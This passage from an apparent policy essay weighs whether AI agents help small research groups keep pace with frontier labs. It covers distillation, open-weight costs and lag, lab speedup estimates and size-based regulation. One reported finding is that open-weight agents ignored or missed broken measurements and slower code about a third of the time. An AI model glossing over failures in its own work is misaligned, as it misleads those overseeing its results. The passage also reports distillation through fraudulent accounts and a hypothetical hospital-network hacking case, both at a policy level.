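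Epoch AI's estimate is for companies with about a tenth of a frontier lab's compute, and Epoch doubts that distillation makes up the whole difference. The estimate is of little use for a team of five, which doesn't pretrain a model at all. If that team doesn't distill, it has to pay people to write worked solutions or do without them.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. It made further accusations in September:

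| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million from May to July |

None of these is a small outside group. Alibaba is one of the world's largest technology companies, and the others are well-funded developers of large models. According to Lambert, such companies distil because chips are scarce in China and they have more money than they can spend on them, so they buy other companies' computing through an API. Small groups are usually short of both money and chips.

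The volumes are also far beyond a small group's budget. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as the models distilled from R1 were trained on. At the price assumed above, that would cost up to $2.5 million, though some of the tokens would be prompts, which are cheaper.

Lambert's analysis of the February figures is probably the most useful, because Lambert considers what effect the data could have had. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. The other two companies together may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve fine-tuning meaningfully. Lambert still doesn't think distillation was crucial to these companies' abilities. Lambert's judgement about DeepSeek is now out of date, since the July figure is 80 times as large and covers only two weeks.

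It isn't clear how much of the later volume became training data. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these for training. Anthropic reports that, in its own experiments, distillation produced a significant improvement with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no numbers.

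Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and the company has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the firms it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for chip export controls it already supported. But OpenAI has made a similar accusation, alleging wide-scale distillation by Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Two months earlier, when US officials made the same charge about Moonshot's Kimi K3, researchers objected that there was no evidence for it, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

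In September, China's commerce ministry called the US claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The same newspaper had asked Alibaba about an earlier accusation in June, but the company had not replied when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published.

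The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary. Anthropic objects to the fake accounts and the unauthorised copying. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that the phrase "distillation attack" will give the method a bad name, although academics and small companies depend on it. The US government makes a similar distinction. LawAI, a think tank, quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

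The big labs' terms have long forbidden customers from using outputs to build competing models, and academics used to worry about this a good deal. Lambert wrote in February that no lab had taken action against a smaller model builder. But the labs have made their models harder to learn from. Google began hiding Gemini's full reasoning, probably to prevent distillation, so a team that wanted to repeat *s1* could no longer collect the same kind of data from Gemini.

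Open-weight teachers avoid both problems because they show their reasoning and their licences often allow what the American labs' terms forbid. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert expects developers to keep moving towards them. Thinking Machines, a well-funded American start-up, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Open-weight teachers also make possible a newer method, on-policy distillation, which Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists among the techniques behind this year's frontier models. The student writes its own answer and the teacher scores it token by token, so the student is corrected on its own mistakes. This requires the teacher's probabilities, which a group can read off if it runs the teacher on its own machines.

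## Open-weight models: what changes when a group holds the model itself

A group needs a model's weights to read its probabilities when using it as a teacher, retrain it as it likes, run it without usage limits, and keep it after the developer has moved on to newer models. But the best open-weight models are now so large that few small groups can run one on their own, and by most estimates these models are several months behind the best closed ones.

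### What a group can do with the weights

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. A group with the weights of a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 can change the model, but it can't repeat the training or check whether the training data contained the answers to a test.

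Changing the model can take a lot of memory. With the usual optimiser, each parameter needs about 16 bytes during training, which hold the parameter itself, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 430 GB, which fits on a server with eight 80 GB chips. A model with a trillion parameters needs 16 TB, which takes 200 such chips. A group can avoid most of this with low-rank adaptation, which freezes each large matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 7,168 rows and columns and the thin matrices are 16 wide, the group trains about 229,000 numbers instead of 51 million. It still needs enough memory to hold the frozen model.

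Retraining can make an open model better at one research task. Wizwand's *Kernel Generation on KernelBench AVG Level-1 2 3* lists results from March 2026 for models writing GPU kernels in the same agent framework. Alibaba's Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, beat the baseline's speed on 62% of tasks. A model of the same size, apparently Qwen3 after reinforcement learning on kernels, did so on 70%. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the baseline on 77% of tasks but had a lower average speed-up than the retrained model.

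A group with its own copy also gets the model it asked for every time. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports that when the company tested Claude Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon, a set of long software tasks, 35% of the tasks triggered a fallback to a weaker model. A downloaded model can't be switched off by government order, as Fable 5 was in June, and the group can rerun an experiment on exactly the same model years later. There are no usage limits, and no provider keeps the prompts, which also means no provider can notice misuse.

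The developer still decides what the model can do at release. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, before releasing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) reports that this cut the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%. A group that wanted the missing ability would have to train it back in.

### What it costs to run one

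A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB at 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB for working memory, mostly the model's record of the text processed so far. Hyperstack, a GPU rental company, has a guide to running Kimi K2.6, one of Moonshot's earlier models, on a single eight-GPU server. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month.

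Kimi K3 is nearly three times as large, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only 104 billion of them for each token, but which ones it uses can change from token to token, so all of them have to stay in memory. That takes about 1.4 TB, or three eight-chip servers at a total of $72 an hour. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more chips to serve the model efficiently, and 64 would cost $192 an hour at the same price per chip. Newer chips have more memory, so a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300s could hold the model, though each B300 costs more to rent.

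Paying per token is much cheaper than hosting the model unless the group keeps many agents busy. Moonshot's API charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that GPT-6.1 Sol costs no more and Claude Opus 5.5 only twice as much, so open-weight models aren't always cheaper.

An agent's bill depends mostly on what it reads, because it sends its whole history back to the model at every step. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Omokage*, ran 840 coding-agent sessions in which the agents read about 93 tokens for each one they wrote. Of the tokens they read, 98.2% were already in the provider's cache, for which Moonshot charges $0.20 per million. With that mix, every million tokens that K3.1 Pro writes would cost

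91.3 × $0.20 + 1.7 × $2 + $10 ≈ $32

K3 generates about 33 tokens a second through its API, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). An agent running continuously at that speed would generate about 118,000 tokens an hour, for less than $4. The three servers would pay for themselves only if about 19 agents ran day and night and the servers could sustain that speed for all of them. Agents that spend much of their time waiting for experiments generate far fewer tokens.

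A small group would therefore rent servers for control or privacy, and rarely to save money. A cheaper option is to use one of the many companies that host open-weight models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. The group would still depend on hosted access, but if it lost one host, it could get the same model from another. Groups can also share servers. Zhang and colleagues ran their open-weight models on RiVault, a shared service that the Japanese research institute RIKEN supports.

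Or the group can use a smaller model. One with 27 billion parameters takes 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter and fits on a good gaming GPU. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models of this class match the frontier's performance within a year.

### How far behind the open models are

Most estimates of the lag use the same method. They take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the time between the two releases. Even so, estimates for a single model vary several-fold:

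| Measure | How far behind Kimi K3 was at release |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary score) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | more than 7 months |

The Progress Index figure is from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and the others are from scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

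The choice of tests explains much of the difference. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and open-weight developers have worked hard on both. Epoch's index instead estimates a single capability c for each model, and a difficulty d and slope a for each test, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. K3's poor result on FrontierMath therefore lowers its estimated capability, even if it does well on everyday coding.

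The estimate is also imprecise. scaling01 estimates K3's capability at 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's index, closed models reached the bottom of that range in December 2025 and the top in April 2026. K3 came out in July, so its lag on this index could be from under three months to about seven.

Open models do worse on tests that their developers can't see. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, they were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Cloutier and colleagues suggest this is partly because developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public test. Cloutier's group still prefers Fable 5 for daily work, even though K3 scored higher on the tests the group selected. But private tests may also exaggerate the gap. Testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a badly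 configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

The lag also depends on the skill. Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of software task a model can complete. Barry estimates 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. K3.1 Pro nearly matches Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work at a command line (65.7% against 66.4%). But on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild whole programs, it scores 31.5%, against 65.0% for a leading closed model.

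Headline figures usually give the lag on release day, when it is smallest. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because no better open model had replaced it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. For a group that relies on open models, the average lag matters more than the lag on release day.

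It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models now catch up about twice as fast in each new era, taking 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable agent. Both findings can be true, because the closed labs had released several better models by the time an open model matched Opus 4.5. A group using open models is probably three to five months behind on ordinary coding and more than seven months behind on unfamiliar or very hard problems.

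### How well they do AI research

On tests close to AI research, K3 did about as well as the closed models of last summer. The model card gives these scores:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench (improving a model by further training) | 36.6 | 41.4 | 34.6 | 34.1 | 34.3 |
| MLS-Bench-Lite (machine-learning research tasks) | 48.3 | 49.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 | 40.4 |
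| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 13.0 |

Moonshot ran many of these tests itself, and the fallbacks probably lowered Fable 5's score on SWE-Marathon. But Prime Intellect's optimiser runs, which did not involve Moonshot, gave similar results. K3 did about as well in them as Claude Opus 5, but much worse than Fable 5.

Evidence conflicts on how well K3 writes GPU kernels. Moonshot gave several models up to 24 hours each on a set of four kernel-writing tasks, and reports that K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and well ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 also puts K3 at the frontier on KernelBench, together with Fable 5. But when Zhang and colleagues had 28 models convert 30 numerical programs into GPU code in November, with no budget limit, K3 was far behind the leaders.

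They compared each result with a theoretical speed limit for the original algorithm:

speed limit = min(peak calculation rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Gemini 4 Neon averaged 2.0 times this limit and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.6 times. K3 averaged 0.32 times, the highest of any open-weight model, including K3.1 Pro. A program can beat the limit because the formula assumes ordinary number formats and the original algorithm. The leading models switched to faster, less precise formats and recovered the lost accuracy, or replaced the algorithm, which no open-weight model did.

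Neon and Opus 5.5 are newer than K3, which explains part of the difference. Moonshot's tasks also included components of K3's own design, which may have favoured K3. Neon's average benefits from shortcuts that real applications would rarely allow, such as skipping all the intermediate steps of a simulation. Such shortcuts don't explain Opus 5.5's lead, because Opus 5.5 also averaged 1.6 on the 24 programs where no model changed the algorithm.

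Differences in how the agents worked may explain more. When a change made the code slower or a measurement was invalid, open-weight models ignored or missed the problem 34% of the time, compared with 9% for closed models. An agent that does this is risky to leave running overnight. Slow kernels also reduce the number of experiments a group short of chips can run. The 30 sessions with Neon cost $421, or about $14 per program, so such a group could lose much more without the best closed model than it saves in fees.

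### If hosted access ended

If the closed labs stopped serving outsiders, but small groups could still use K3.1 Pro through another host or a shared server, how much of their research speedup would they keep?

A group using an open-weight model would probably keep most of the time that a hosted agent saves on coding. In the hypothetical 30-week project, a hosted agent made the coding steps five times as fast and saved 7.5 weeks. If an open model made them only three times as fast, the group would still save 6.2 weeks, or 82% as much. If the open model's work also took an extra week to check, the group would save 69% as much. Even these estimates may be too pessimistic, given how little changed when developers switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in June.

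The group would lose more in automated experiments. In the first 24 hours of Prime Intellect's test, K3 cut 165 training steps, 59% of the 280 that Fable 5 cut. Today's closed models are stronger than Fable 5, but K3.1 Pro is also stronger than K3. The group would lose little in open-ended research, where agents using either open-weight or closed models contribute few good ideas. It might gain in data generation, because it could see an open-weight teacher model's full reasoning and probabilities.

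A reasonable guess is that the group would keep 60% to 80% of its uplift, but this could easily be wrong. Nobody has compared the same research group's output with open and closed models, and the kernel results suggest that the group would lose far more of its uplift on some tasks than on average.

Hardware is the larger uncertainty. If other companies also stopped hosting open models, a group without $72 an hour or a university cluster would have to use a model that fits on one or two chips. In Zhang and colleagues' test, one such model, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, ignored at least half of the performance problems in its own code. It could still help with routine coding under close supervision, but the group might keep less than half of its uplift.

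The share would also change over time. Some open-weight developers use closed models to grade outputs and write training tasks, so ending hosted access for everyone could delay the next open release. Until that release, the group could keep using the model it had downloaded, but the model wouldn't improve unless the group retrained it.

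## Whether access brings small groups closer to the large labs

A small group can become much faster and still fall further behind, because the large labs also use agents, get new models earlier and run far more of them. A group gets closer to the labs only if its relative uplift (its own speedup divided by the labs' speedup) is above 1. No published study has measured relative uplift directly. The labs have published a good deal about their own gains, but most of it consists of companies' assessments of their own staff.

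### What the labs gain

OpenAI has given the most detail. Some of the figures in the table come from its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. The rest are from its November report, as covered in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
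|---|---|---|
| Agent use per day, median researcher | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Agent use per day, 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |
| Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks finished without human help | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks finished without human help | 13% (March) | 35% |

The dollar figures value agent use at API list prices, so they rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model. Running time measures activity, not useful work. The success rates are more informative, but OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

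OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount, which implies a surprisingly small gain. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as the full team without agents, agents make each person 1.67 times as productive. If a team's output depends on labour to the power a and on compute to the power 1 − a, the two answers are consistent only when a is about 0.41, and agents make the whole team about 1.23 times as productive. These estimates rely heavily on a hypothetical question. People may have disliked the idea of trading away colleagues, and they may have imagined going back to an older agent instead of none.

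Anthropic's estimates are higher. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its best internal benchmarks were having trouble keeping up with its models.

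That estimate may already have been too low. In November, METR published an outside assessment based on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and on interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

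METR's assessment is the best evidence on what a lab gains, because METR doesn't work for the lab. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts free model access from AI companies but no payment. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, though, and outsiders can't check most of its reasoning. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

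A lab that progresses twice as fast must be getting far more than twice as much from its researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into training it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that compute. If training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, then

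progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

and with experiment compute unchanged, labour has to become 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as productive. Cotra thinks the figure is now nearer 10, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Redwood Research's estimate of 5.3 falls inside the range of 4 to 9, while Anthropic's own estimate of 40 is far above it.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12-fold, which fits this calculation well. But in May, METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. The 12-fold figure deserves similar caution.

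Outsiders report smaller gains. The median technical worker in METR's survey thought AI made their work 2 times as valuable, and the social scientists who received Claude Code started 14% more projects. These figures measure different things from METR's 1.9, and both the survey and the trial date from early 2026, before the latest models. But unless small groups gain far more than this, their relative uplift is probably below 1.

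### Why compute favours the labs

Most of a large lab's compute goes to experiments, so a lab with more compute can test more ideas as well as train larger models. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI concluded that companies that far behind probably couldn't close the gap by using compute more efficiently.

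Efficiency gains narrow the gap only if the smaller company gains more than the larger one. If both improve by the same factor, a ten-fold gap stays ten-fold. Distillation favours the smaller company, but Epoch AI doubts that it cuts the compute needed for a broad set of capabilities by a factor of ten.

Innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, favour larger companies. Gundlach and colleagues found that these innovations bring the largest efficiency gains. A small group may not be able to tell that such an idea works. One lab researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2, so a group that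 could only afford to test it on a GPT-2-sized model might drop the idea after a week.

Having less compute encourages developers to take risks. A lab that uses an untested design for a huge training run loses a lot if the design fails, so it may prefer one it trusts. DeepSeek, with much less compute, developed methods that made training and running models cheaper. Epoch AI still expects most major innovations to come from the companies with the most compute, as scaling laws and reasoning models did.

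A five-person team is much further behind the large labs than MiniMax is. Epoch AI expects frontier labs to soon have data centres with millions of GPUs. A team with eight GPUs has 1/125,000 as many as a site with one million. No known efficiency gain comes close to making up that difference, so the team can't train a competitor to a frontier model from scratch, however good its agents are.

### Where cheap labour helps small groups more

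Agents could plausibly still help small groups more than large labs. They mainly supply labour, which is what small groups lack most, while extra labour at a large lab has to wait for GPUs.

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former lab researchers to imagine that their company had 900 times as much research labour, with compute growing at its usual rate. They guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting in a queue. They expected the largest gains in small experiments, which are most of what a small group does and where writing the code often takes longer than running it.

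OpenAI's experience in August also suggests that its researchers always have more experiments to run. After the company restricted work on its Astra-class models for security reasons, the number of GPUs allocated to those models fell by 59% in the workloads it analysed. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. If GPUs had been plentiful, more of the freed ones would probably have sat idle.

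The bottleneck formula shows when each side gains more. Suppose an agent makes coding and analysis five times as fast, and consider three invented projects:

| Project | Coding and analysis | Waiting for runs | Other human work | Total before | Total with agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, question about a large model | 35 days | 45 days | 20 days | 100 days | 72 days | 1.39 |
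| Small group, question about a small model | 60 days | 10 days | 30 days | 100 days | 52 days | 1.92 |
| Small group, the lab's question with a tenth of the GPUs | 35 days | 450 days | 20 days | 505 days | 477 days | 1.06 |

Using the same agent for both questions, the group gains on the lab on the small-model question, where its relative uplift is 1.92 / 1.39 = 1.38, but falls further behind on the large-model question, where it is 1.06 / 1.39 = 0.76. The lab used to be about 5 times as fast as the group at large-model work and is now 6.6 times as fast.

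A large lab working on the same small-model question would also finish it 1.92 times as fast, or faster with a better internal agent. The small group has an advantage only because the lab spends most of its time on other things. Outsiders should therefore do best on questions that labs neglect, such as how to run models on cheap hardware or how to test other companies' models.

It's also unclear how severe the labs' compute bottleneck is. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this, so outsiders can't tell whether agents have found ways to get more from each experiment or Anthropic has enough GPUs for now.

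If agents eventually do all the research work, labour will stop being scarce for anyone who can pay to run them. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has said that the pace of progress would then depend almost entirely on compute. Small groups would lose the only advantage they have under this argument.

### How ideas spread

A group can benefit from a large lab's discoveries without having the lab's compute, because knowing that something works lets the group skip the experiments that failed. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

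But large labs also get ideas from small groups. They read academic papers, hire the people who write them, and can copy open-weight models as easily as anyone. When a university lab publishes a better training method, every large lab can have an agent test it the next day.

Copying also takes time. Epoch AI notes that even a company that instantly understood a rival's method might need three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them the cost of finding out what works.

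The labs can also reveal less of their work than small groups can. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Academics usually have to publish to get jobs and grants. If agents make both sides more productive but the labs keep more of their results secret, small groups will contribute more to the labs than they get back. How much this matters depends on how long a lab can keep a secret when its staff often change jobs.

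### Later and more limited access

*Model access for third-parties* lists five causes of the gap between insiders' and outsiders' access, ordered by how serious its author expects them to be: labs withhold their best models, release others late, add safeguards, charge high prices or limit use, and don't let outsiders fine-tune.

Anthropic provided an example of the first in August, when it disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was more capable than its best released model, Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company didn't intend to release it. Staff were using the model heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering. Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been in April.

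The access gap matters more as agents take over more of the research. A better internal agent adds little while most of the work still depends on people and GPUs. If agents could do 95% of the work, the bottleneck formula would give an overall speed-up of 4.2 times with a public agent that does its share five times as fast, and 5.9 times with an internal agent that does it eight times as fast.

Release delays have varied. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3 for selected organisations and planned to offer it to paying customers within days. It was already running training experiments on Astra-class models in July. The Rundown AI notes that people inside a lab also learn how to use a model before outsiders get it, and keep that experience afterwards. Mowshowitz adds that the recent acceleration is clear only when you include unreleased models. Public models alone show a jump at Mythos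 but otherwise no change in the rate of progress. This suggests the gap between internal and public models has recently grown.

The same delay also leaves a small group further behind when the large labs progress faster. At 1.9 times the old rate, a lab makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in about eleven.

The forecasts quoted in *Model access for third-parties* take this much further. They come from the AI Futures model, and they also cover outsiders whose models are only three months older than the insiders':

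| Forecast date | Insiders' speed-up | Outsiders' speed-up, three months behind | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | about 2 times | 0.7 |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 0.11 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 0.05 |

These numbers come from a forecasting model and depend on progress accelerating. If uplift doubled every three months, a three-month delay would always leave outsiders with half the insiders' uplift. In this forecast the doubling time gets shorter, so the same delay leaves them with a shrinking fraction. The calculation also assumes that outsiders can afford to run their agents as heavily as insiders do. If they can't, the real gap would be larger, although according to the essay the table probably overstates it.

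The essay also predicts that public models will lag the best internal ones by 3 to 6 months. Its author gave a chance of perhaps 10% that the models that labs were about to release last summer would be the last that almost anyone could buy. Later models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gone on sale.

Safeguards widen the gap when they block outsiders from work that insiders can still do. The labs can remove them for particular users, as OpenAI did when it gave METR an unrestricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate. A start-up or a PhD student is less likely to get such an exception.

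Price is the easiest part of the gap to calculate. Five people who each used as much agent time as OpenAI's median researcher did in October would spend $12,000 a day at list prices, or about $3 million over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile they would spend nearly $29 million. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimates that the value of OpenAI's use at list prices has recently doubled about every month, which a group with a fixed budget can't match for long.

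Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that the labs have something like 10,000 times as much computing as the public. At that ratio, OpenAI's median of about $2,400 a day would correspond to a user who spends 24 cents a day. The estimate may be fair for a member of the public, but a researcher who spends $75 a day is behind OpenAI's median by a factor of 32.

Even a factor of 32 probably matters less than it seems. In METR's speedrun tests, the newest models gained about the same amount each time the budget doubled, and 32 times the budget is only five doublings. OpenAI's figures also suggest that many researchers can't make good use of unlimited agents, since the heaviest users run about ten times as much as the median user. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, attributes a similar spread in August to a few people being comfortable running many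 agents while most use them sparingly. Two outsiders who are very good at running agents might get more from $500 a day than a typical insider gets from $2,400.

### What a group can do without catching up

For some dangers, relative uplift doesn't matter much. Suppose a model with a certain level of hacking skill can break into hospital networks. A small group that reaches that level a year after the labs can still attack any hospital that hasn't improved its defences. The group needs only this one skill, so it could start from an open-weight model and train it further on hacking. Epoch AI thinks that training on a stronger model's outputs saves much more compute when a developer wants a narrow capability than when it wants a broad one.

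Projects such as *s1* and Sky-T1 show that narrow training works on a small budget, but they don't show that it works as well for dangerous skills. Training data for those skills is harder to get, and a program can't always check the results. Hacking is one of the easier cases, since a program can check on a test machine whether an attack succeeded.

The labs' lead can reduce this kind of danger if defenders use it. A company that gets a stronger model a year before attackers can find and fix its weaknesses first. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. But the lead helps only organisations that can get the stronger model and have staff to act on what it finds, and a small hospital may have neither.

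A small group can also invent a method that others scale up, as happened with Muon. If a group finds a way to cut the cost of training by 20%, it saves $1,000 on a $5,000 run, while a lab that adopts the method saves $20 million on a $100 million run. This widens the gap between them in dollars, but it also speeds up the whole field. Agents make such discoveries somewhat more likely because they let a group try more ideas on small models, although most of the improvements agents have found on their own so far have come from tuning.

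## Whether small groups' work becomes harder to see

A small group with a dangerous skill is a bigger problem if nobody knows the group has it. Large labs are few and conspicuous, so governments and the public can watch them. This "visibility advantage" is one reason to prefer that frontier research stay in a few large companies. The phrase can also mean that large labs see new capabilities first, because they train the strongest models. But a lab that sees a danger early isn't necessarily easy to watch. For example, it might find in March that its new model can break into hospital networks, and the government might not hear about it until June.

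### What makes a large lab conspicuous

A frontier company can't easily hide its size. It buys huge numbers of chips, its data centres need so much power that electricity companies have to plan for them, and its thousands of staff talk and change jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If an outside organisation can follow a company's spending this closely, a government can too.

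Renting 64 H100 chips for a month costs a team of five about $138,000 at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Anthropic spends more than 70,000 times that each quarter. The team leaves traces, such as a cloud bill and a few accounts, but so do thousands of ordinary businesses. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that the US export-control agency keep track of sales of American chips. This would help the agency notice a company that buys 100,000 chips, but would do little to identify someone who rents 64 from that company unless the company checks its customers.

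Coding agents also make some of the usual signals less reliable. If five people with agents do work that used to take twenty, a staff count understates how much work the group does. The same may happen at large labs, but they will still need large numbers of chips.

### Laws that rely on size

The European Union, California and New York all use size to decide which developers to watch. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Both routes require the Commission or the panel to know that the model exists.

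California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Anyone who trains such a model must publish a short transparency report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

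New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same computing threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment also replaced an earlier compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue threshold. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires incident reports within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's.

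A group that only rents a model has no duties under the New York law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, including through an API, don't count as frontier developers.

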